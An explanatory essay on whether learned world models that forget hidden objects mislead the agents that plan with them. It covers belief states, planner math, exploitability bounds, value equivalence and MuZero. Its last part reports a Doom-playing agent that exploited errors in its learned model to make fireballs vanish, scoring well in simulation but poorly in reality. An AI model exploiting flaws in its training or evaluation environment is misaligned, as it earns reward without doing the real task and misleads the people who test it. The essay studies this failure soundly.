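# Whether learned world models that ignore object persistence mislead agents that plan with them

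## World models, object persistence and the ways an agent uses them

A world model is a learned model that predicts future observations or states from past ones and an agent's actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing programs use such models to try out actions before taking them. Suppose a household robot puts a pan in a cupboard, shuts the door, wipes the counter, and then plans how to fry an egg. It uses its world model to predict what it will see if it opens the cupboard, and the predicted image shows an empty shelf, although the pan is still there. A robot that acts on this prediction will look for a pan somewhere else or give up on frying the egg.

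This model lacks object persistence, the property that an object, and any change made to it, stays in the predicted world until something alters it, whether or not it is in view. In *PAN 2*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same example, a jar in a cupboard, and warn that without persistence "whatever the agent stops looking at is lost". Current models fail at this only in some tests. Persistence was one of the two best-scoring abilities for each of the six video models that Chen and colleagues compared. Results are much worse in tests where things keep changing out of view. It is harder to establish whether any of these failures leads an agent to a worse decision.

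### What counts as a world model

World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) traces the term "world model" to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality. Researchers now use the term in different ways. In *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a narrow sense, in which a world model predicts what would happen if an agent took certain actions and how good the result would be. They also describe a broad sense that covers anything that generates plausible futures, including a video generator never used to choose an action. Much of the evidence on forgetting comes from models of this broad sort.

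Tian, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFoundry*, break the job into three operations:

$$h_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{infer}}\; z_t \;\xrightarrow{\text{step forward under } a_t}\; z_{t+1} \;\xrightarrow{\text{draw}}\; \hat{o}_{t+1}$$

Here $h_t$ is the history, everything the agent has observed and done so far. The model infers an internal state $z_t$ from it, updates that state for an action $a_t$, and predicts an observation from the result. Repeating the update with a chosen action each time gives a rollout, a sequence of predicted steps. The model may never include the pan in the state, may lose it during an update, or may keep it in the state but leave it out of the predicted observation.

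Tian and colleagues go on to make persistence part of the definition. They count a system as a world model only if an action leaves a trace in the state that constrains later predictions. That is a reasonable standard to build towards, but as a definition it would rule out world models that forget, so the looser sense given at the start is more useful here.

### Why the current picture is not enough

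A shut cupboard with a pan in it looks the same as a shut cupboard without one. This is an example of partial observability, which means that the current view does not determine the state of the world, i.e. what is where and how it is moving. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, applied methods from operations research to choosing actions under partial observability. The standard approach is to act on a belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states given everything the agent has seen and done so far. According to *A Model Approximation Scheme for Planning in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, the belief state captures all the past information useful for choosing an action.

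After an action $a$ and a new observation $o$, the agent updates its belief $b$ by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a) \sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

The sum carries each possible state forward under the action, and the factor in front weights each result by how well it fits what the agent now sees. The robot watched the pan go in, so it starts by assigning probability 1 to "pan inside". Shutting the door does not move the pan, and the shut door looks the same whether or not the pan is inside, so the probability stays at 1 however long the robot spends at the counter.

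A model that uses only the current frame can predict what is in a closed cupboard only from base rates. If three in ten of the cupboards in its training videos held a pan, it will predict a pan with probability 0.3. That would be a good guess for someone new to the kitchen.

Keeping the last known state is also not always enough, because hidden objects can move. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) opens with the example of a robot that turns away from a moving cart and must still know where the cart has gone. The robot has to keep updating its belief about the cart's position while the cart is out of view.

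### Four ways to lose something

Failures of persistence come in several forms, and they have different consequences for an agent.

1. The object vanishes. The cupboard opens on an empty shelf. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *World Observer*, call this a lost state.
2. The object returns in its old state, one that it had already left behind when the agent last saw it. A half-melted ice cube is whole again. Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, check for exactly this, a process that has undone itself while nobody was looking.
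3. The object stops changing while unseen. One of Ma and colleagues' test scenes has an air mattress with an open valve; when the light goes out, the mattress stops deflating. Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core*, describe a cat that should jump onto a bed while the camera points elsewhere. The camera comes back, and the cat may still be on the floor.
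4. An edit made by the agent is undone. The robot moved the pan from the hob to the cupboard, and the model puts it back on the hob. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongWM-Bench*, list the disappearance of such traces among the ways a long interaction goes wrong.

The list omits some oddities, such as the duplicate cats that Lu and colleagues also report, or an object that sticks to the frame and moves with the camera. An undone edit and a return to an old state can produce the same picture, but they are worth distinguishing because each step of a plan relies on the results of the agent's earlier steps staying in place. A model that undoes the agent's own work can therefore spoil a plan even in a room where nothing else moves.

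### Where a model keeps the past

Some models carry a recurrent latent state, a fixed-size block of numbers, from one step to the next. The model updates this state with each observation and action, and everything it retains about the past has to fit inside. Earlier agents in the Dreamer line work this way, and Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, treats such states as approximations to a belief state. Training penalizes a model for forgetting a pan in a closed cupboard only if the clip lasts until the cupboard opens again, because no predicted frame has to show the pan before then. Chen and colleagues, working with a different kind of video model, saw persistence improve most when training moved to longer clips. This fits the explanation, though the video resolution also increased at that stage. Quantities that never appear in the picture are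 even harder to track. Li, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *From Pixels to States*, give the example of a game in which the same blow kills one opponent but only wounds another, depending on how much health each had left.

Other models work directly from recent frames, called the context window, and keep no information from before it. *A Mesh to Remember* (Shin, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual window for video models that generate step by step as 24 to 72 frames, or 0.8 to 2.4 seconds at 30 frames a second. The model generates anew anything that returns after a longer absence. Ma and colleagues excluded one system from their scored comparison because its 41-frame window no longer included the object when the camera returned.

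A common remedy is to store old frames and retrieve them when the camera revisits a place. This helps prevent objects from vanishing but makes the other failures more likely, because the retrieved frame shows the place as it used to be. *WorldCraft* (2026) explains that when an object moves while off screen, the stored features still encode its position before it left view, and the model's attention, the lookup by which it draws on its memory, confidently reproduces that old position. This matters little in scenes that don't change, but in Li and colleagues' example the player has demolished a building, and it reappears on the next visit.

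A system can also store the state separately, as a map of the scene or a table of objects. This record does not degrade over time, but it can be wrong. Shin and colleagues show this with a map that stores appearance by location. After someone moves a bin off camera, the map still has the bin in its old place and nothing in the new one. Their own system stores appearance by object surface, so the stored appearance moves with the bin. This works because a separate program already tracks the bin's location.

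McMillen and Yilmaz compared two kinds of memory, a map and a table, in a simulated room of sliding blocks. The map is part of FloWM, a learned model that can shift the map's contents at five built-in velocities. FloWM found 89% of the hidden blocks when those velocities covered their motion, but only 11% of blocks that moved diagonally, even after further training on such motion. The table kept 93% of the diagonal blocks but lost almost all of those moving two cells at a time, until the researchers added that speed to its list. The table had an advantage because the simulator gave it nearly exact positions, while FloWM worked from pixels. Each memory failed on motion that its designers had not provided for. FloWM's 89% also depends on the network used to read its memory. A simpler read-out found only 66% of the blocks from the same memory, so some of the remembering took place in the original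 read-out network.

Something must also keep the table up to date. If a learned model does this, its mistakes enter the table and can accumulate, as *Programmable World Model* (2026) argues. The paper's system instead updates the table with a small engine that follows explicit rules, which avoids these errors as long as someone can write the rules.

### What the agent does with the predictions

In decision-time planning, the agent compares rollouts of several candidate plans before it acts. From history $h_t$ it looks for the actions with the highest predicted return:

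$$a^*_{t:t+H-1} = \arg\max_{a_{t:t+H-1}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{H-1} \gamma^k \hat{r}_{t+k} \;\middle|\; h_t,\, a_{t:t+H-1}\right]$$

where $H$ is the number of steps it looks ahead, $\hat{r}$ the predicted reward and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) gives the example of GPC, which leaves an already trained robot policy untouched (a policy is the rule by which an agent picks its next action) and uses a world model to rank and refine the actions that the policy proposes. Often the agent carries out only the first part of the winning plan, looks at the real result and plans again. That set-up is a closed loop.

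In training in imagination, the simulation happens before the agent acts. A reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on the world model's rollouts instead of on real experience, and afterwards the policy can act without simulating anything. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as amortising imagination into the policy. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cites LUMOS, which practises skills over long rollouts inside a learned model and then transfers them to a real robot with no further tuning. If the model loses track of an object during training, the policy can learn a lasting bad habit, whereas the same error during planning spoils only one choice.

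The remaining use is testing a policy. The model takes the policy's action, predicts what the policy would see next, feeds that prediction back to the policy, and repeats. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) describes this loop for robots. In WorldGym, a second model that reads images and text then scores the generated trial. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) extends the idea to safety, where a failed trial on a real robot could hurt someone. People must then decide which policy to release. If a policy leaves a pan on a lit hob and the model drops the pan from the scene, the simulated kitchen can look clean at the end and the policy can pass. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns more generally that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that reaches new states. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* notes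 that the same learned model can now be used both to train a policy and to audit it. A habit the policy learned because the model dropped objects would then be tested in a model with the same flaw.

### From a forgotten object to a bad decision

A world model's forgetting misleads an agent only when the model forgets something that matters to the agent's choice and nothing corrects the error in time.

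Tests of video models mostly measure whether the models forget objects, without measuring how that affects agents that plan with them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a world model would ideally be judged by how much it improves agents' decisions, and they describe their scores as a proxy that they can compute at scale.

Forgetting an object changes an agent's decision only if it changes which option the agent ranks first. A robot deciding which way to leave the kitchen can forget the pan and still choose the same route. For this reason, Yu and colleagues hold that a model's accuracy is well defined only relative to the policies and values in question. Kim makes the converse point that good prediction does not guarantee good control. A model could get nearly every pixel of a kitchen right but leave out the small red light that shows the hob is on.

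In a closed loop, the robot may correct its mistake by opening the cupboard anyway, seeing the pan and replanning, losing only a few seconds. Correction fails if the mistaken step is irreversible, or if the agent, believing the cupboard empty, never opens it. It also fails if no real observation arrives, as is normal inside a rollout. Yu and colleagues report that many models look strong when they predict from a real history but degrade sharply when they must continue from their own output. When an agent trains in imagination on a frozen model, one that no longer receives new real experience, no later observation reveals the pan.

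When an agent plans poorly with a world model that forgets objects, the forgetting may not be the cause. The same model may also misjudge friction or contact, and the planner may be exploiting an error unrelated to memory. To settle the question, an experiment would have to keep the agent, the task and the rest of the model fixed and change only what the model remembers. King, Xue and colleagues (2026) did the modelling half of this in *Echo-Memory* by putting different memories into one video model and measuring which of them brought the same object back when the camera returned. But no agent chooses actions in their experiments, because the camera follows a path fixed in advance.

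## How one forgotten object can change a plan

A robot carrying a box through a doorway has to fetch something from the next room and come back. In plan A, it puts the box down in the doorway and walks on. If the doorway is clear when it returns, the trip takes 6 steps. If the box is in the way, the robot has to use a longer route, and the trip takes 16. In plan B, it first sets the box aside, out of the doorway, and the trip takes 8 steps. Nobody else is in the building, so the box stays where the robot leaves it. Plan A therefore takes 16 steps, 8 more than plan B.

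Suppose the robot plans with a world model that sometimes loses the box once it is out of view, and let $p$ be the probability that a rollout of plan A does so. The average predicted cost of plan A is then

$$6p + 16(1-p) = 16 - 10p$$

A planner that averages over many rollouts picks plan A only when this falls below 8, which requires $p$ to be above 0.8. The model could therefore lose the box in three rollouts out of four, and score terribly on a test of object persistence, and the robot would still correctly set the box aside.

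The threshold depends on the length of plan B as well as on the model. If plan B took 15 steps, plan A would have the lower average as soon as $p$ passed 0.1, but choosing it would waste only one step. In this example, a planner that averages can easily waste a few steps, but it wastes many only when the model forgets the object most of the time.

### Keeping the best of many rollouts

If the planner runs plan A ten times and keeps the best result, one rollout with a clear doorway is enough to make plan A look like a 6-step trip. Even when $p$ is only 0.2, the chance of at least one such rollout is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The robot therefore nearly always leaves the box in the doorway, even though the model is right in four out of five rollouts.

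The table gives the probability that the robot picks plan A under three rules. If the robot averages ten rollouts, it picks plan A only if the box disappears in at least nine of them.

| Chance that a rollout forgets the box | One rollout | Average of ten | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5% | almost 0 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 20% | about 4 in a million | 89% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 74% | almost 100% |

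More computation makes the averaging planner safer here (as long as $p$ is below 0.8) and makes the other one worse.

It is easy to build a best-of-ten planner by accident. Many planners use the cross-entropy method, which samples a batch of candidate plans, scores each in the model, keeps the best-scoring ones and samples new candidates near those. If the model's predictions are random and each candidate gets one rollout, then scoring ten slightly different ways of leaving the box in the doorway is like drawing ten times for the same plan and keeping the luckiest result. Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes*, guard against this by giving all candidates in a round the same random noise, so that no candidate wins because it drew luckier noise than the others. They also average over eight futures for each plan.

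Averaging offers less protection when the alternative action earns nothing. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) gives an example in which a planner compares the mean results of two actions over $N$ imagined episodes each. One action always earns nothing, so the planner chooses the other if it succeeds in at least one imagined episode, which again has probability $1-(1-p)^N$. The model in that example is accurate, so the imagined successes can happen. With a forgetful model, an agent that chose the same way would pursue successes that cannot happen.

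Decision analysts call the general effect the optimizer's curse. Whoever picks the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. *SAFER* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes it in self-driving cars, where a planner that searches beyond the driving in its model's training data tends to choose manoeuvres whose value the model overestimates.

Overly optimistic predictions don't by themselves show that a planner has exploited the model's errors, though. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared the return that the model predicted for each executed plan with the return actually received from the environment. For every planner, the predicted return was too high by about 2 at the shortest planning horizon and about 2.5 at the longest. The overestimate was hardly larger for a planner that follows the model's gradients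 than for one that samples, although following gradients might be expected to find errors faster. The paper attributes the shared bias to how it trained its value estimates, which are deliberately biased upward.

All of this assumes that the errors differ from one rollout to the next. Some models are deterministic, and others lose a particular box every time, for instance because it has left the context window. All ten rollouts then contain the same error, and neither averaging nor sharing noise makes any difference.

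### What replanning can repair

Replanning after every step would keep the robot from walking into the box, but it wouldn't save any of the 8 wasted steps. While the robot is in the next room, each new frame shows only that room, so nothing in view contradicts the belief that the doorway is clear. By the time the doorway comes back into view, it is too late to set the box aside at the start, and the robot has to take the long way round. The figure of 16 steps already includes the best route from that point, so replanning can't reduce it.

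Looking back just after putting the box down would have helped the robot more, because it could then have moved the box in a few extra steps.

Fresh observations also do not change the model's forecasts. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) first tested a planner that saw only the opening frame and then relied on its own predictions. It succeeded in 23% of episodes when it looked five steps ahead and in 36% when it looked thirty steps ahead. With the five-step horizon, showing the planner the real outcome after every step helped only a little, because each new plan still compared a short predicted sequence with a distant target.

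The robot that detours at the doorway still gets home, but late. Chowdhury and colleagues work through a case in which an agent may never reach its goal. The direct path crosses ice and takes 10 units of time if the ice holds. Halfway across, the agent falls through with probability 0.5 and is stuck until the episode ends at 50 units. The direct path therefore takes 30 units on average, while a detour takes 20. In their other example, one of two doors is locked at random. Picking the wrong one adds 8 units, so guessing takes 14 on average, while first checking a switch that shows which door is open takes 12.

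Chowdhury and colleagues explain why an ordinary planner crosses the ice even though it replans every few steps. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the mean of the possible outcomes, and the mean of crossing and falling shows no fall. The planner then scores the predicted future by its distance from the goal, so even a fall scores well if it happens near the goal. Replanning can't help once the agent has fallen, because the fall is irreversible. Their own planner samples several futures and scores each by the time still needed to reach the goal, so a future with a fall scores very badly. It had the highest average success rate on nine tasks with irreversible outcomes.

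In their tasks the world is random, and the model blurs the possible outcomes together. Forgetting an object is a different fault, and sampling more futures may not fix it. If the agent cracked the ice on its way out and the model no longer represents the crack, the agent may cross safely in every sampled future.

Now suppose a blocked robot runs out of battery and cannot recover, which we count as 50 steps. Plan A's predicted average becomes $50 - 44p$ steps, and the averaging planner picks it only when $p$ is above about 0.95, because being blocked now counts for more steps. The best-of-ten planner still picks plan A 89% of the time at $p = 0.2$, because a single 6-step rollout is enough to make it choose plan A, whatever happens in the others.

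### When a model puts two plans in the wrong order

In the doorway the damage begins when the model ranks plan A above plan B. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, make such a reversal their definition of model exploitation. Let $J_{\mathcal T}(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ in the real world, whose rules for what follows what are $\mathcal T$, and let $\mathcal T'$ be the rules in the model. The two are exploitable if, among the policies under consideration, there are $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

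$$J_{\mathcal T}(\pi) > J_{\mathcal T}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi') > J_{\mathcal T'}(\pi)$$

This definition requires only that a reversed pair exist. The usual one is narrower and requires an agent to adopt behaviour that scores well only in the model. For example, an agent playing Doom made the fireballs in its model disappear.

In a third plan, C, the robot carries the box the whole way, which takes 12 steps. When $p$ is 0.5, the model predicts an average of 11 steps for plan A, so it ranks A above C. Plan A really takes 16 steps, so the model is exploitable. But the reversal does no harm here, because the robot still chooses plan B, which takes 8 steps.

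Plan C also illustrates the paper's main result. The model predicts that plan A takes 11 steps, but it really takes 16, so the model will wrongly rank plan A ahead of any plan that takes between 11 and 16 steps and whose length it predicts correctly. The more plans there are to choose from, the more likely it is that one falls in that range. Bhamidipaty and colleagues prove that in a rich enough set of policies, the model always ranks some wrongly, unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real world does or one of the two makes all policies equally good. A set is rich enough if it contains some policy together with all small changes to its action probabilities.

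The proof compares which small changes to a policy would improve it in the model and in the real world. If the two disagree anywhere in the set, some small change improves the policy in one and worsens it in the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. Otherwise, the two agree throughout a small region. Because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, this agreement forces the model and the real world to rank policies the same way everywhere.

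The reversals also occur among policies that a sensible agent would consider. The result still holds when the set is restricted to policies within any fixed margin of the best, or to nearly deterministic policies. It does not hold for every finite list of options, such as the two plans in the doorway, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no simple condition for distinguishing safe lists from unsafe ones.

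### How far ahead a flawed model can be trusted

Some reversal is nearly always present, so it is more useful to ask how large it can be. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model $\varepsilon$-exploitable if some policy's value is more than $\varepsilon$ higher than another's in the model but more than $\varepsilon$ lower in the real world. Their bound relies on the simulation lemma (Kearns and Singh, 2002), which limits how far a policy's value in a model can be from its real value. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) gives the tightest version.

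Imagine running the same policy in the real world and in the model, side by side. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next state, taken over all states and actions. At each step, at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of the probability that the two still have in common stays in common, so after $t$ steps at least $(1-\delta)^t$ remains. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model predicts them correctly, the value error is at most

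$$h - \frac{h}{1+(h-1)\delta}, \qquad h = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $h$ is the effective horizon, roughly how many future steps count. The original lemma adds up the error step by step and ends up counting the same lost probability more than once. For $h = 100$ and $\delta = 0.1$ it allows an error of 990, although no policy can earn more than 100. The bound that Lobel and Parr proved gives about 91. They also note that an agent that adopts the model's best policy loses at most twice the value error.

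Setting the value error equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $h$ gives what Bhamidipaty and colleagues call the safe horizon:

$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\,1+\varepsilon+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+\tfrac{4\varepsilon}{\delta}}\,\right]$$

No reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible as long as the effective horizon is at most $H$. For $\varepsilon = 1$, the most reward that a single step can bring, $H$ is $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$. A model with $\delta = 0.01$ is then safe for 11 steps, and a model with $\delta = 1$ is safe for 2. Planning about 100 steps ahead requires a $\delta$ of about one in ten thousand. Even within the safe horizon, a planner can lose up to $2\varepsilon$.

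Because $\delta$ is the worst case over all states and actions, one forgotten object can determine it. Suppose a model is perfect except that it always deletes one box when the robot turns its back on one doorway. In that situation, the box is still there with probability 1 in the real world and probability 0 in the model. So $\delta$ is 1, and the guarantee covers two steps, even for a robot that never goes near that doorway. If the model deletes the box one time in five, the guarantee covers about three steps, although a robot that averages its rollouts would choose correctly every time. Slow forgetting gives a much smaller $\delta$. A model that loses the box with probability 0.01 in each predicted frame has a $\delta$ of 0.01, but after 22 frames out of view, the probability that it has lost the box is about 0.2.

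The bound is tight because some worlds reach it, but others fall far short. In a three-state example with $\gamma = 0.9$, Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared actual reversals with the largest their theorem allows. One model produced a reversal of 0.66 where the theorem allowed 8.79, and another produced one of 4.35 where it allowed 8.52. A third ranked all the policies correctly, though the theorem allowed a reversal of 5.58. Beyond the safe horizon, the guarantee no longer holds, and whether anything goes wrong depends on the task and the planner.

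The theorem also covers only worlds that have finitely many states and that the agent sees in full, but the agent can't see a box behind a wall. The doorway fits the theorem only if the planner's state includes the box's position. A partially observed world can in principle be rewritten as a fully observed world of beliefs, but beliefs vary continuously, and Bhamidipaty and colleagues leave that case to future work. For forgotten objects, the formula is therefore a guide to how errors and horizons trade off, but it can't give an exact number of safe steps for a video model.

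An obvious response is to plan less far ahead. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, repeated an earlier experiment on small random worlds and found that this often works. Agents that learned their models from little data performed best in the real environment with a moderately shortened planning horizon, and the best horizon grew longer as the amount of data increased. Making plans robust to occasional random actions had a similar effect. Both methods limit how closely the planner can fit its behaviour to the model's mistakes.

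A shorter horizon doesn't help at the doorway. A robot that looks only a few steps ahead never simulates the way back, so forgetting the box doesn't affect its plan. But it also has no reason to set the box aside, so it picks plan A because dropping the box is quicker. The bound that Arumugam and colleagues quote from the earlier work has a separate term for this short-sightedness. Cutting $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.9 allows a loss of up to 90 from that term alone, when the most any policy can earn is 100.

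### The case for letting a model forget

The safe-horizon theorem counts every lost object as the same kind of error. A model that deletes a picture from the wall has a $\delta$ of 1, just like a model that deletes the box, though no plan in the building depends on the picture. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that a model should be free to drop such things. Its capacity is limited, and any it uses on the picture is unavailable for the things that make one plan better than another.

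They make this precise with the Bellman operator, the calculation by which many planners work out what a policy is worth. It adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of wherever the policy leads next:

$$\mathcal T_\pi[v](s) = \mathbb E\left[\, r(s,A) + \gamma\, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy takes in state $s$, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $v$ is the current estimate of how good each state is. A model is value equivalent to the real world, for a given set of policies and value functions, if this calculation gives the same answer in both. Everything else about the model may be wrong. If the building had a second door just as close as the first, the robot's model could stop representing the box and still evaluate every plan correctly.

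Grimm and colleagues also show that training a model to predict what happens next can miss a value-equivalent model even when one is available, because the training tries to capture everything. In their experiments on small navigation, catching and balancing tasks, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies, especially when the models had little capacity. More recently, *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) supports this for planning with images, finding that gains in planning follow a decision-based measure more closely than prediction error.

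The best evidence for this side is MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained its model to predict the reward, the value of the position and the move that a search would choose. Its internal state did not have to match the real one or contain enough information to redraw the screen. MuZero nevertheless equalled AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at Go, chess and shogi, and it set a new record average across 57 Atari games. In Go, planning with the learned model worked as well as planning with the true rules, even with searches of 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than those used in training.

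Training on values could even help with persistence, because it can penalize the model for forgetting the box while the box is still out of view. A model that learns to predict values should give plan A a lower value as soon as the robot lets go of the box, because the value of that position includes the later detour. This works only if the robot met blocked doorways often enough in training to learn how much they lower a plan's value.

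But a model that can safely forget the box for one errand may not be able to for the next. Grimm and colleagues prove that the set of permitted models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only the true model is left, so a household robot with many tasks can safely forget less. Their theory also assumes that the agent already has a well-defined state to work from, as it does in Go, where the whole position is on the board. When the box is behind a wall, the agent must build that state from memory, and the theory doesn't specify what to remember.

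The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) connects value equivalence to MuZero's training objective, but He, Moerland and colleagues found in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023) that the trained models fall short of it. They trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the values the models predicted with the true ones. The errors grew as the models predicted more steps ahead, even for the agent's own way of playing, and were larger still for action sequences it would rarely choose.

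He and colleagues then let the program search without its policy prior, which is its learned sense of which moves are worth trying. They also had it evaluate positions by random play inside the model, so that the result would depend only on the model. This search worked with the true rules, but with the learned model it failed completely on two of the three tasks. The policy prior normally keeps the search among familiar moves, where the model is accurate. MuZero's success is therefore good evidence that a model can leave out a great deal and still support excellent play, but weaker evidence that a planner can safely use such a model to judge unfamiliar plans. If a robot has always set its boxes aside, plan A is unfamiliar because the robot's model has had no chance to learn the effects of a blocked doorway.

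## A Doom player that made fireballs disappear

In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained an agent to play a level of the shooting game Doom by letting it practise only inside a learned model of the level. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the model's monsters from harming it. They describe this in *World Models*, which shares its title with the 2026 survey mentioned earlier, and in a conference version, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018).

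### An agent in three parts

In the level, Take Cover, monsters at the far end of a room shoot fireballs at the player, who can move left, move right or stay put. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute). An average of 750 over 100 games counts as solving the level.

The agent has an encoder, a predictor and a controller. The encoder compresses each frame into 64 numbers, $z_t$. The predictor is a recurrent network that takes those numbers, the agent's move and its own hidden state $h_t$, which is 1,024 numbers holding whatever the network retains of earlier frames. It outputs a probability distribution over the next frame's 64 numbers and the probability that the player dies. The controller picks the move from a weighted sum of everything the other two parts supply:

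$$a_t = W\,[\,z_t \;\; h_t\,]$$

It has 1,088 weights, one for each number it reads.

Reading the hidden state gives the controller a memory, which can help a lot. Ha and Schmidhuber also trained controllers for a car-racing game, in the real environment. Controllers that used only the encoded frame scored 632 on average, and those that also used the hidden state scored 906.

For Doom, they recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained the encoder and predictor on them. The predictor then replaced the game. At each step, the program drew the next 64 numbers from the predicted distribution and passed them to the controller. The game ended once the predicted probability of death exceeded 50%. An evolutionary algorithm tried 64 controllers at a time, ran each through 16 of these imagined games and shifted its search towards those that survived longest on average. The predictor stayed frozen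 throughout, so no real frame could correct it.

### How the agent put the fireballs out

In some early rollouts, the agent moved in a way that kept the monsters from ever firing. In others, a fireball began to form and the agent's movements extinguished it. Movement can't do either in the real game.

Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the case in *AI Finds A Way*, which collects 26 anecdotes about unexpected machine behaviour. They class it with agents that break the intended limits of their training environment, rather than with agents that game a badly chosen reward. That seems right, because the reward matched the aim of the level, which is to survive as long as possible, but the agent was earning it in a simulated world with the wrong rules.

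The model represents a fireball only as a pattern in the encoded frame and the hidden state. In the real game, a step to the left moves the player but does not affect a fireball already in the air. In the model, that step is an input to the calculation of the whole next frame, and nothing in the design prevents it from changing the fireball too. The model has to learn from recordings of random play that the player's steps do not affect fireballs, and it learns this only for the kinds of movement recorded. A deliberate sequence of moves can bring the hidden state to values that never occurred in random play, where the predictions may be badly wrong.

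Reading the hidden state helps the controller find such sequences. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal memory. Someone watching the screen has to wait for a fireball to appear, but the controller receives the numbers the predictor uses to compute whether one will appear. It can't overwrite those numbers, but every move it makes affects them. If some weights happen to steer the hidden state away from fireballs, a controller with those weights survives longer, and the evolutionary algorithm moves its search towards them.

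A fireball that disappears in mid-flight is a failure of persistence. It is an unusual one because the fireball is in full view and the agent's own movements remove it. A monster that never fires is an error about dynamics, or how things behave, because no object has gone missing. Ha and Schmidhuber don't give separate scores for the two tricks.

The model also got the number of monsters wrong, but this did little harm, since agents trained in later versions of the model still played the real game well. The encoder accurately reproduced the brick pattern on the side walls, which doesn't affect survival.

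### What randomness changed

The remedy was to make the model's predictions more random. The predictor represents the future as a mixture of alternatives, so that a monster may shoot or may hold its fire, and a setting called the temperature, $\tau$, controls how often the program picks the less likely ones. The usual method is to raise each alternative's probability $p_i$ to the power $1/\tau$ and rescale:

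$$p_i(\tau) = \frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

Suppose the predictor gives a monster a 5% chance of shooting on the next step. At a temperature of 1, the chance stays at 5%. At 0.5 it falls to about 0.3%, and at 0.1 to less than one in a trillion. At 1.15 it rises to about 7%. A higher temperature also adds noise to whichever alternative the program picks.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures and tested each agent in 100 real games. The ± figures show how much the scores varied between games.

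| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, and the best earlier result on the public leaderboard was 820.

The top row probably doesn't show cheating, though it looks like the most extreme case of it. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters never shoot, whatever the agent does, because the model always stays with the most likely alternative. Any controller would survive under those conditions, so the agent learned nothing about dodging and did about as well in the real game as random play.

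At a setting of 1.00, which kept the randomness the predictor had learned from the recordings, the agent already solved the level, though it scored 277 points fewer in the real game than in the model. At 1.15 it scored higher in the real game. The noisy model was harder than Doom because its fireballs swerved and the agent could die without any visible cause.

Added randomness probably defeats the trick because putting out a fireball means steering the hidden state to particular values, and noise at every step pushes the state away from them. The noise also makes monsters that hold their fire in one game shoot in the next. Each controller's fitness was its average score over 16 games, so a trick that worked in two or three of them added little to its fitness, while dodging worked in most. But the temperature changes every prediction at once, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the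 improvement came from fireballs that stopped vanishing and how much from monsters that started shooting.

Too much noise also hurts, as the bottom row shows, so someone has to choose the temperature. The model's scores are a poor guide for that choice, because the agent that scored highest in the model did worst in the real game. Noise also would not bring back a fireball that the model dropped every time it left the frame.

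For harder tasks, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed repeating a cycle in which the agent plays the real game, the model trains on the new recordings, and the agent practises in the improved model. If the agent tries to put out a fireball in the real game and gets hit, the next version of the model trains on a recording of that failure.

### A ball through the bottom of a cup

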